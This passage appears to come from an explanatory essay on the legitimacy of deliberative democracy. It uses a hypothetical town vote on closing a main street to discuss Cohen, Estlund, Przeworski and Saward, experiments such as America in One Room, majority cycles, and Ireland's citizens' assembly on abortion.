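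The town's vote is legitimate on the 1987 account, because everyone took part and the false figure did persuade people. The later essays suggest a criticism, since nobody was assigned to challenge the table. If the town had appointed someone and she had missed the error too, Manin would have little to object to. Yet he also held that deliberation gives voters the view they would have wanted to express if they had known the contrary evidence earlier. The residents would certainly have wanted to know about the decimal point. The meeting failed them by that standard, but the standard lies outside the meeting, because it depends on what they would think with better information.

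### Cohen: preferences that fit the cage

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen changed step 2, which counts whatever preferences people hold after the procedure. His ideal in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) is an association whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative Democracy*). An outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals, a test close to Habermas's (D). Preferences formed in other ways carry less weight, and Cohen singles out two kinds of these.

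Elster made adaptive preferences famous in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but that is a poor reason to keep them from him, because he stopped wanting them only when he found them out of reach. The change happened without his noticing, so his preference is adaptive in Cohen's sense, which means that it shifts with his circumstances without any deliberate contribution from him.

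People can also adjust their desires on purpose. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Shaping theory to adapt to reality* reproduces Cohen's example of Stoic slaves, who see that slavery is their only possibility and train themselves to want to be good slaves to feel less frustrated. They act on desires they have thought about, but Cohen denies that they act autonomously. He calls their preferences accommodationist because they are psychological adjustments to subordination.

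The town may have both kinds. A resident who has slowly lost interest in evenings out because the last bus leaves at six resembles the fox. A shopkeeper whose landlord opposes closure may talk herself into opposing it too, because she can't risk losing her lease. Free deliberation is supposed to help each of them differently. The resident has to give reasons for her view, and "I have got used to it" won't convince anyone who would like a later bus. The shopkeeper may have her reasons ready, so asking for them achieves little. She needs a discussion in which nobody has power over her, so that she has no subordination to adjust to.

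A landlord who deliberates with tenants still owns their building after the meeting, and Cohen accepts that a good meeting is not enough to make the outcome legitimate. In Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he writes that gross inequalities of power undermine any confidence that reasoning will decide the matter. Deliberation needs a background of free expression and association, and powerful parties must not be able to walk away from a result they dislike. Many actual meetings fail this standard, and applying it requires looking at leases and wages as well as speaking time.

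The filter does not catch the misprint, because the residents believe something false but have not resigned themselves to anything and are not dominated by anyone. Whether the vote is legitimate then depends on how one reads Cohen's test. The imagined equals could agree to keep the street open if they have only the briefing, but probably not if they reason from correct information. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, favours a reading on which ideal deliberation sets the standard and actual meetings only approximate it. A decision that fails to match the ideal result is then illegitimate, however well people ran the meeting. On this reading, the council would have no right to rely on the town's vote, even though nobody would know that the vote was illegitimate.

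### Estlund: why not toss a coin?

The philosopher David Estlund rejects the last step, which says that nothing distinguishes a good procedure from a bad one if each satisfies its own participants. He thinks some procedures are better at finding the right answer, and he argues for this by asking what fairness alone would justify.

People must want something from a vote besides fairness. If democracy were valuable only because it treats everyone equally, the town could toss a coin, which would be much cheaper. A coin toss favours neither side and gives all residents the same influence over the result, because none of them has any. But few people would feel bound by a coin toss about their main street.

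Holding a discussion first does not answer the objection. Suppose that after a fair discussion 90 residents favour closure and 10 oppose it, and the council then tosses a coin between the two views. This is also perfectly fair, and arguably fairer to the 10, because their view is no longer at a disadvantage for being unpopular. Anyone who objects that the coin ignores the better arguments, which won over 90 people, is judging those arguments by a standard that does not depend on the procedure. Estlund concludes that it is not a stable position to hold both that a procedure is good at recognising reasons and that its outcomes are correct only because it produced them.

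A defender of fairness can answer that voting, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. Estlund would ask why that should matter unless their judgement has some value. But it could also matter because majority rule leaves fewer people living with a decision they reject. So the coin example shows that fairness is not enough, but we need a further argument to show that what is missing is a tendency to be correct.

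Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that experts are not entitled to rule just because political questions have correct answers. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and they need not submit to someone whose expertise they reasonably doubt. Estlund also rejects Rousseau's view that legitimacy depends on each decision being correct, which meant telling outvoted citizens that the vote proved them wrong. He compares these citizens to someone who draws a card from a pack of 1,000 moral statements, knowing that 999 are true. If her card says that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, she can accept that it is almost certainly right and still not be ready to make that judgement herself.

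David Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires that the procedure be fair and that it can be judged, on grounds acceptable to all reasonable citizens, to be better than chance at finding correct answers and the best of the procedures that beat chance. Its decisions are then binding because the procedure tends to find correct answers, even when a particular decision is wrong.

He compares this to a jury trial. A jailer may not release a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, and a vigilante may not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them both even if they don't believe it. It would not have this force if courts chose the guilty at random, so courts' tendency to get things right matters.

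Condorcet's 1785 theorem offers one way to prove that majorities beat chance. It shows that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each of the 100 residents has a 55 per cent chance of being right, more than half of them will be right about 82 per cent of the time. Estlund declines to rely on this theorem, partly because people can share a bias and do worse than chance. The misprint creates such a bias. If it lowers each resident's chance to 45 per cent, more than half of them will be right only about 13 per cent of the time, and inviting more people to read the same briefing makes a correct majority even less likely. Estlund relies instead on the ordinary benefits of talking, where participants are sincere, come from varied backgrounds and can easily hear one another's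 views.

Epistemic proceduralism handles the town's mistake better than its rivals. The vote was wrong but still binding, like the verdict of a careful jury that relied on a mislabelled blood sample. Residents who lost can still say that the majority was mistaken, and the council has a reason to correct the result if the error is discovered. Estlund adds that some decisions are too unjust to bind anyone, but keeping a street open is not that unjust.

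The answer depends on how one describes the procedure. Well-run town meetings may do better than chance, but meetings that use this briefing do not. Estlund can say that the procedure should be judged by its general type, since he allows voters to do badly on some questions as long as the procedure is right more often than not. But if the council's briefings regularly contain such errors, the relevant type is "meetings this council briefs", and the decisions lose their authority. Someone also has to say which citizens count as reasonable. Estlund excludes people who think their race should rule others, but he leaves the full list open, and the regress can start again with the question of who should complete it.

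### Przeworski and Stokes: what interested speakers teach

The political scientist Adam Przeworski accepts that discussion shapes preferences and asks who benefits. *Deliberation and Ideological Domination* (Przeworski 1998) opens with a remark Hillary Clinton made after her health-care plan failed, about opponents whose messages were "effective politically even though substantively wrong". A new belief about what a policy will do can be enough to change someone's preference, as with the silt on the Bloomfield Track.

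A car-park owner in the town can win residents' votes by persuading them that closure would ruin the shops they already care about. Their aims stay the same, but they vote for his interests while believing that they are protecting their own. *Thinking through Democracy* (Neblo, 2005) quotes Przeworski's complaint that he knows of no account of deliberation in which talking can lead someone from a true technical belief to a false one. When interests conflict, Przeworski says, people have to examine an argument "through the optic of the interests of the speakers".

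Susan Stokes, another political scientist, raised a similar worry in *Pathologies of Deliberation*, a chapter in the same book. She describes how speakers with a stake in a policy induce preferences in the public by spreading convenient beliefs about the policy's effects. If politicians then follow public opinion, they are following preferences that the speakers induced. This damages step 1, because the outcome does follow the voters' preferences, even though the speakers shaped those preferences to produce it.

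Neblo finds Przeworski's complaint "remarkable", given that Habermas was almost obsessed with how power distorts communication. Habermas and Cohen treat deliberation as a standard for judging discussions, and a campaign of deception fails that standard. This answers the charge that the theorists are naive, but Neblo concedes that it does not answer the worry about practice. If attempts to approach the ideal mostly helped skilled deceivers, the theory would be a bad guide to action.

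He suggests testing the theory piece by piece. Some theorists partly define good reasons as those that come out of free discussion, so looking for evidence that free discussion produces them would be circular. One can still check more specific predictions. If someone agrees in a discussion that he pays less than his fair share of tax, and then resists a law that would make him pay it, the discussion has not had the effect the theory predicts. This test would detect hypocrisy but not the misprint, because the residents voted exactly as their discussion led them to.

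Another reply concerns the speakers' motives. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, imagines people on a beach forming a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. A tall man argues that the tallest person should go in front, secretly hoping someone will photograph him making the rescue. His motive is selfish, but he has to offer a reason that bears on saving the swimmer, and the others can assess it. Pettit thinks things go wrong if the man instead bargains, refusing to help unless he goes in front. The reply works well when listeners can judge the reason for themselves, as the people on the beach can because they see how tall he is. Few residents, however, can check what happened to shop takings in another town.

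We can say that speakers misled people about their own preferences only if we have some idea of what those people would otherwise have preferred. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* defines people's interests as their "hypothetical enlightened preferences", or what they would prefer with access to all the information, including information about others. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, similarly describe "full-consideration" attitudes, which people would hold after unlimited reflection on unlimited information. By either standard, the residents voted against their interests, whether the false figure came from a clerk's mistake or the car-park owner's lie. But nobody can observe such preferences, and the residents would endorse their change of mind until they learned the true figure.

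A lie and a misprint do differ over many decisions, because honest mistakes should favour different sides at different times, while deception tends to favour whoever can pay for it. Estlund would give the weaker side some countervailing power, even if this makes politics look less like an academic seminar. The town might give the closure campaign money to hire its own analyst, who could also have found the misplaced decimal point.

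### Saward: equal votes

The British political theorist Michael Saward doubts that any of this shows that deliberation is the source of legitimacy. He returns to step 1 but sets aside the question of where preferences come from. In his view, citizens are equals, so a democratic decision is legitimate when they have voted for the outcomes they prefer in an open society. He welcomes good discussion beforehand but considers it secondary.

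Saward points out that even Cohen expects deliberation to end in a majority vote when people still disagree. People can also deliberate alone, by reading and weighing arguments, so it is unclear why public discussion should get special credit. And if legitimacy depends on how closely a discussion approaches an ideal, someone has to decide how close is enough. Saward asks how many people must take part, for how long, on which issues, and whether anyone has to change her mind. He also asks how much deliberation took place in the long queues at South Africa's first democratic elections in 1994, though it would be strange to make the legitimacy of those elections depend on the answer.

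His most serious charge is that the theory excludes people. He borrows an argument from the German sociologist Claus Offe, who would let a government discount preferences because they harm the people who hold them, but not because of their origin. Cohen filters preferences by origin, so if a resident has always wanted to drive down the main street and doesn't care to discuss it, her view may count for less than her neighbour's.

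Cohen has a fair answer to the charge about exclusion. His filter works through the conditions of the discussion and takes away no one's vote, so the resident who won't discuss her view still votes at the end. The charge does hold against anyone who would replace everyone else's votes with the conclusions of those who deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a related objection on behalf of people who did not take part. She warns that nothing guarantees that "deliberative" and "democratic" will always go together, and argues that a defender has to show why each requires the other.

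Saward's own position has a similar weakness. He requires an open society, presumably because votes under censorship would mean little even if the authorities counted them equally. That is a condition on how people form their preferences, and it is as hard to measure as the quality of a discussion. Estlund's coin is also a problem for him, since equal treatment alone doesn't explain why the town should count votes rather than flip a coin. The most plausible compromise treats equal votes as the minimum and deliberation as an improvement on it. Saward grants that this sounds reasonable but complains that the theorists have not said it. Accepting the compromise also means giving up Manin's claim that legitimacy comes from deliberation itself.

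Saward would reject the town's decision even without the misprint, because only 100 residents voted. If the council held a referendum and every newspaper repeated the figure of 30 per cent, he would consider the result legitimate but mistaken. He accepts that democratic decisions can be "wrong, ill-informed, misguided", and his remedy is better education for voters. A referendum would at least include shopkeepers who never read the briefing, and one of them might know someone who trades in the other town.

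## Three experiments on how deliberation changes opinions

The theorists disagree about what makes a decision legitimate, but they all make assumptions about how discussion affects people's opinions, and experiments can test some of these. Three well-known experiments had quite different results. In Colorado, people in two cities moved further apart in their opinions after talking among themselves. In Dallas, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. In north-eastern Australia, most of the change came before the formal discussion began. None of the three groups had the power to decide anything, so outsiders had no decision to reject. The experiments are mainly useful for showing which opinions change and why.

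### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, report an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Some came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the rest from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They met in small groups with people from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more uniform.

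In group polarization, members of a like-minded group move further in the direction they already leaned. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) summarises two explanations that Sunstein has offered. One is that the group's pool of arguments is unbalanced. Suppose six residents who want to close the main street each know two arguments for closure, all different, and the same argument against it, about parking. Each of them can hear ten new arguments for closure and none against, so they may become more extreme even if they weigh every argument sensibly. The other explanation is social comparison. People notice where their friends and allies stand and move to keep up with them, which can happen without any arguments.

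The two cities discussed the same issues and moved in opposite directions, so the week's news or answering a question twice is unlikely to explain the shifts. But people talked only with others from their own city, so the experiment can't show whether mixed groups would have behaved differently. Another experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people from each city to mixed groups and keeping everything else the same. The size of the shifts also doesn't show how much came from unbalanced arguments and how much from social comparison.

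If each city had voted after its discussions, both results would have passed the test in step 1 of the circularity, even though the organisers could have predicted each result from who was invited.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll partly because ordinary polls ask people about questions they have hardly considered. One opinion among millions makes almost no difference, so most people have little reason to study a policy in depth. An opinion among a few hundred counts for more. The method has four steps:

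1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. They prepare a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee whose members disagree with one another checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend. They talk in randomly assigned small groups, with moderators trained to hide their own views, and put questions to panels of experts who disagree.
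4. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.

Where possible, a control group also answers both surveys without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

These steps address both explanations of what happened in Colorado. Mixed groups and a two-sided briefing should make the arguments more balanced. Private answers, with no vote or show of hands, should reduce the pressure to go along with the group.

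Fishkin claims that the final survey shows what the public would think about an issue under good conditions. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (2025), an article about his latest book, he says that evidence from real cases shows deliberation can reduce polarization and deepen public judgement.

He claims that the participants resemble the public and that the conditions are good. Anyone can check the first part by comparing the participants' ages, education and initial opinions with those of the population. Survey data alone can't confirm the second, because it is partly a judgement about how people ought to make up their minds. For example, using the method with each of the town's two briefings would produce two answers to what the public "would think".

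### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 from its national survey panel. The participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 from Thursday to Sunday.

The organisers chose immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy as the five topics, largely from an earlier survey of what the public wanted the candidates to discuss. They selected 47 proposals from candidates and other policymakers. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend.

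Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15 per cent of each party had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most party members with a view were on the same side as their party's extreme. Some of the largest changes in average ratings were on these proposals:

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
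| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 2.5 → 1.6 | 5.8 → 3.5 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |

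Participants' opinions changed a lot over the weekend. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home first fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for the newborn bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group's views hardly changed. Participants also warmed to the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

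The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and 20 of the changes were significant relative to the control group. The 20 include the trade agreement, where the gap barely shrank but both parties ended up in favour. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an article by the organisers in Persuasion, says that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarization, but in the 2021 paper this is true only of people who had started at 0 or 10. Anyone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, so some of their movement is due to the limit of the scale. But people in the control group who started at 10 had the same limit, and the participants moved significantly more than they did.

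Which party moved more depended on the issue. Republicans did most of the moving on immigration. Democrats did on several expensive economic proposals, saying they worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different conditions. That is some evidence that the participants responded to reasons. But they also spent three days getting to know people from the other party. Because they answered the questionnaire privately, they didn't have to agree in public, but they could still have found an argument more convincing because they liked the person who made it.

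Comparison with the control group shows that something about the weekend changed participants' opinions. It doesn't show whether this was the briefing, the moderators, the experts or each other's company, because every participant had all of these.

### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again over the following year. They combined the 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the participants showed little sign of lasting change in their policy views.

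The two groups nevertheless differed sharply in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". By July, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and knew more about who controlled Congress.

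This result needs more caution than the changes over the weekend, because the two groups differed from the start. Before the event, the control group's average score was 0.33 points more conservative than the participants', a larger gap than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved the participants' overall average. People in the control group were also less educated and more likely to own their homes. To account for these differences, the researchers used the control group to predict each participant's vote from their initial views and background. The predictions worked well for most people but underestimated support for Biden among participants who had started between 3 and 5 on the scale.

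That adjustment covers only the differences the researchers measured, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusual in other ways. But in the first survey, the two groups had almost identical views about whether people who disagreed with them had good reasons, so such differences are a less likely explanation. The organisers also say that a 2021 project on climate and energy affected participants' votes in the midterm elections.

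Fishkin and colleagues are not troubled that policy views reverted. They argue that a public consultation should use the opinions people hold while the issues are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual media. This is a good answer if the participants forgot the arguments, but a weaker one if they heard new objections at home and changed their minds again for good reasons. Like Thomas, who agreed with whichever doctor he saw, they gave different answers in different settings, and someone has to judge which setting was better. Asking them in July to state the best arguments on each side would have helped show whether they had forgotten them.

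### The jury on the Bloomfield Track

*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) examines a jury of twelve people who ranked options for the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage area. The jurors first took in information and then discussed it formally, and the paper found that their attitudes changed more in the information phase. It describes much of what happened in that phase as "deliberation within", which means weighing the arguments in one's own head. If this is what matters most, governments might be able to encourage it among millions of people who will never sit on a jury.

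Surveying jurors between the phases, as well as at the start and end, lets researchers see when opinions changed. But the information came first, when jurors had the most left to learn, and discussion might have produced the larger change if it had come first. The jurors also knew that a discussion was coming. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgements. Jurors may therefore have listened more carefully during the information phase because they expected a discussion, and posting the same information to people at home might achieve much less.

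Fishkin and colleagues claim that when researchers have separated the parts of a deliberative poll, information alone has changed opinions little or not at all. One study they cite, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment built into a 2002 poll of about 130 residents in and around New Haven, Connecticut. The participants discussed how much passenger service the local airport should have and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. All of them received a briefing beforehand. On Saturday morning, half the groups discussed the airport and half discussed tax sharing. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again before the groups swapped issues.

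At that midpoint, both halves had read the same briefing and had the same chances to chat beforehand. They differed mainly in which issue they had just discussed. If those who had discussed tax sharing had changed their views on it more than the others, the morning session was the likely cause.

The formal sessions explained much of the change in opinion on tax sharing but not on the airport. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has larger effects on less prominent issues, and New Haven residents had already heard a lot about the airport. These results only partly support the claim that information alone does little. On the airport, the briefing or conversations before the weekend may have mattered more than the sessions. Even on tax sharing, the morning session included a panel of experts, so it combined discussion with new information.

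If people mostly change their minds while taking in information, whoever chooses the witnesses and writes the briefing has the most influence. Who sits in each group and how the moderator behaves matter more if people change their minds while talking.

### Telling reasons from pressure

A survey can show that someone changed her mind, but even she may not know whether she was persuaded or just trying to fit in. Researchers therefore look for patterns that only one of these causes would produce.

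Luskin and colleagues examine three patterns within small groups. A group homogenizes if its members' opinions become less varied, polarizes if its average opinion moves towards the nearer extreme, and is dominated if that average moves towards the views of its socially advantaged members. They find that the extent of each pattern depends on how the deliberation is designed. None of these patterns proves that members were pressured. For example, if a group learns that a bridge is unsafe, its members will have good reason to become more uniform in their opinions about closing it.

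Comparing groups gives better evidence of why opinions change. In a deliberative poll, the groups start out roughly alike and read the same briefing. If the arguments in the briefing are changing people's minds, most groups should move the same way. If each group instead moves towards its own majority's view, that suggests social pressure, or at least that the arguments people heard depended on which group they were in.

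A researcher could also create the two influences separately. Some participants would see only how many others supported each option, while others would read anonymous arguments without learning how popular they were. If people in the first group changed their minds, it would not be because of an argument, but it would not be pure conformity either, since it can be sensible to treat other people's opinions as evidence, as Condorcet's theorem implies. The researcher could then ask everyone who changed their mind to explain the case for their new view and answer an objection to it. People who had merely followed the majority should find this harder.

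### A majority that goes round in circles

Some theorists claim that deliberation also makes people's preferences fit together better, so that a vote gives a clearer answer. Suppose three residents must choose between keeping the main street open, closing it at weekends for a market, and closing it completely.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Close | Weekends | Open |
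| Ben | Weekends | Open | Close |
| Cara | Open | Close | Weekends |

Ann wants as few cars as possible. Ben likes the market but otherwise wants to drive. Cara owns a shop and would rather lose the cars than compete with market stalls every weekend.

Ann and Cara would rather close the street than hold the weekend market. Ann and Ben would rather hold the market than keep the street open. Ben and Cara would rather keep the street open than close it. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a majority cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the first vote is between closing the street and holding the market, closing wins and then loses to keeping the street open. If the first vote is between holding the market and keeping the street open, the market wins and then loses to closing.

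A cycle can't occur if preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be arranged on a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose the residents come to see the issue as how much of the week to ban cars. The line then runs from open to weekends to closed. Ann's and Ben's rankings already fit this line, but Cara's doesn't, because she ranks the weekend market last even though it is next to her favourite. If she changes her ranking to open, weekends, closed, the weekend market beats both of the other options by two votes to one.

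The same thing happens in larger groups. Arrange the voters by where their favourites lie on the line, and take the one in the middle. Her favourite beats any option to its left, because she and everyone to her right prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any option to its right for the same reason. (This assumes an odd number of voters.)

The rankings in a real group rarely all fit one line, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. In the table above, that share is two out of three. A cycle becomes less likely as the share rises. They compared the shares before and after deliberation on thirteen issues in nine deliberative polls, including energy policy in Texas, the two New Haven questions and the future of the British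 monarchy.

On average the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven least prominent issues and by 12 on three moderately prominent ones. On average it didn't rise on the three most prominent issues, which people had presumably already discussed. The biggest increase was on tax sharing in New Haven, from 52 to 80 per cent, where the options ran naturally from no sharing to compulsory sharing.

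Participants came closer to agreeing "about what they are disagreeing about", as List and colleagues put it, but they did not simply converge on one option. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell slightly.

### Whether a shared line makes the result more legitimate

When a majority cycle disappears, the person who sets the order of the votes loses a good deal of power, which people can welcome even if they disagree with the winning option. If the participants had simply given in to pressure to support the same option, we would also expect agreement about the best option to rise, and usually it didn't.

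Participants might still have ended up with preferences that fit a line by copying politicians they identify with. To test this, List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share whose preferences fit a line rose by about 15 percentage points among the more knowledgeable half and by 5 among the rest, so the researchers think learning accounts for at least part of the increase.

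This is decent evidence against mindless copying, but it doesn't rule out framing. The people who answered the most questions correctly may also have absorbed the most from the briefing, including how it described the choice. If a briefing describes coal as cheap and dirty, wind as clean and expensive, and gas as something in between, careful readers will tend to place gas between the other two.

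The choice of line can determine the winner even if nobody's favourite changes. Suppose the briefing had instead been about how much the council should do to liven up the street. Keeping it open means doing nothing, closing it means adding some benches and trees, and running a market every weekend means doing the most. The line then runs from open to close to weekends. Ann's and Cara's original rankings fit it, and only Ben has to change his, to weekends, close, open. Closing the street now beats both other options.

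The weekend market wins on the first line, and closing the street completely wins on the second. On both lines, every ranking fits, the cycle disappears, and all three residents keep their original first choice. Both discussions would therefore get a perfect score on the measure of order, which has the same weakness as the test in step 1. It can show that a vote would have a stable winner, but not that the participants considered the right aspects of the question. It would be stronger evidence if groups with independently written briefings kept arriving at the same line.

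In the poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the line that fitted most participants before deliberation put a directly elected president in the middle, between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle. The number of participants who most wanted an appointed president rose from 69 to 209, while the number who most wanted an elected one fell from 170 to 67. The share of rankings that fitted a line fell slightly overall, from 83 to 78 per cent, but rose among the more knowledgeable participants.

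The line can't explain the winner here, because the leading option had an outright majority of first choices both before and after. The appointed president was also the option on the ballot in the 1999 referendum, but voters rejected it. Most of them had not spent a weekend studying the question, so Fishkin can reasonably say they might have decided differently if they had. The participants' change of mind gave voters a reason to reconsider the proposal, but they still had the right to reject it.

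## The Irish assembly on abortion and the French convention on climate

Irish voters also decided on a mini-public's recommendation. In May 2018, about 66 per cent voted to change the constitution's restrictions on abortion, as a citizens' assembly had recommended. The following year, the French president asked 150 citizens how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". French voters never voted on those proposals, partly because the 150 citizens didn't want them to.

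### How Ireland set the question

Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution in 1983. It inserted Article 40.3.3, which acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother" (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). Only another referendum could change the article.

The government chose the topic. It had promised an assembly without politicians, and the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, passed a resolution giving the assembly five subjects. According to the Citizens' Assembly, these were the Eighth Amendment, the ageing population, fixed-term parliaments, the way Ireland holds referendums, and climate change. The assembly had to consider the Eighth Amendment first. The resolution also provided for an independent chair and 99 citizens. A polling company would pick the citizens at random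 from people entitled to vote in a referendum, according to a Senate debate (Oireachtas, 2016).

Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly. The polling company Red C matched the members to the electorate by gender, age and region. According to The Irish Times' *Citizens' assembly on abortion to meet next month*, it did not ask them what they thought about abortion. This made it harder for anyone to pack the assembly with supporters of one side, but recruitment therefore produced no record of the members' initial opinions, which a deliberative poll would have collected.

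The assembly spent five of its twelve weekends on abortion, between October 2016 and April 2017. Members heard from lawyers, doctors, advocacy organisations and people with personal experience, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). They questioned the witnesses and discussed the evidence in facilitated small groups, and the public could watch the proceedings online.

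### Four ballots

After four weekends, the members suggested what they should vote on. Laffoy led the drafting of the ballot papers, with help from her expert advisers and staff and some input from a steering group of members. The full assembly could then change the wording. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that members had the third paper changed to mention the rights of the pregnant woman. They voted in secret, with these results, which come from the official record, *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens' Assembly on the Eighth Amendment*:

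| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should Article 40.3.3 stay in full? | 12 yes, 79 no |
| Should it go altogether, or should something replace or amend it? | 39 for removal, 50 for replacing or amending |
| What should replace it? | 51 for a clause authorising parliament to legislate on abortion, 38 for the alternative |
| Should abortion be lawful without restriction? | 64% yes |

Of those who answered yes to the last question, 48 per cent wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent wanted 22 weeks and 8 per cent wanted no limit. So only about 31 per cent of all the members chose unrestricted abortion up to 12 weeks. That option would probably still have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head vote, assuming that members who wanted a stricter law preferred 12 weeks to 22 and that those who wanted 22 weeks preferred 12 to a stricter law. Members also voted on particular grounds for abortion,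 and support ranged from 72 per cent for socio-economic reasons to 99 per cent for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life.

The order of the ballots may have affected the result. Members chose between removing the article and replacing it before they knew what the replacement would be, and they never voted directly between removing it and the clause that won the third ballot. Some of the 50 who voted to replace it may have had a different clause in mind, and might have preferred removal to the one that won.

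### From the assembly to the voters

The assembly's report went to a parliamentary committee, which questioned Laffoy about how the assembly had worked. In December 2017 the committee concluded that Article 40.3.3 should be repealed outright, as the 39 assembly members who lost the second ballot had wanted. *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (Oireachtas 2017) quotes the committee's chair, Senator Catherine Noone, on a reason for the change. She said the evidence had shown that doctors did not feel the law supported them in providing necessary care.

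The government then asked voters to replace the article with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. This was fairly close to the option that had won the assembly's third ballot. The new sentence left time limits and the permitted grounds for abortion to parliament, so the public never voted on the assembly's more detailed recommendations.

### What the referendum adds

The referendum's voters had not been through the assembly's selection, briefings or facilitated discussions. They could reject the proposal in secret without giving a reason, and about a third did. The referendum therefore tested the proposal independently of the assembly's procedure. The members' own votes could not do this, because they had formed or reconsidered their preferences during that procedure.

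Refusal was a real possibility. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, count three Irish referendums that followed mini-publics, and voters accepted the recommendation in only two of them. (In the other, in 2015, they declined to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates.)

In the 2018 referendum, voters accepted responsibility for the decision, which the assembly could not have done for them. The result does not prove that the assembly was right, because voters had put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution by the same kind of vote in 1983, and the two opposite results cannot both be right.

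The voters' preferences were not entirely independent of the assembly. Voters could watch its meetings, and campaigners on either side could use its evidence and votes. In Habermas's terms, the argument went from the informal public to formal institutions and back. The assembly also helped decide what voters would be asked. Someone who wanted abortion to be legal after rape but in almost no other case had to choose between keeping the 1983 text and leaving the matter to parliament.

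It is also possible that most voters already wanted change, and that the assembly mainly persuaded politicians that a referendum was safe. Testing this would require comparing voters who followed the assembly with similar voters who did not. If both groups voted for change at the same rate, the assembly probably did not win the referendum by changing opinions directly, though it may still have helped bring the referendum about.

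### Lafont's objection

Some theorists would skip the referendum. If an assembly's members have studied the issue and most voters haven't, a referendum seems to hand the decision back to people who know less. Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory* that letting mini-publics make binding decisions would make a political system less democratic, even if the decisions were better.

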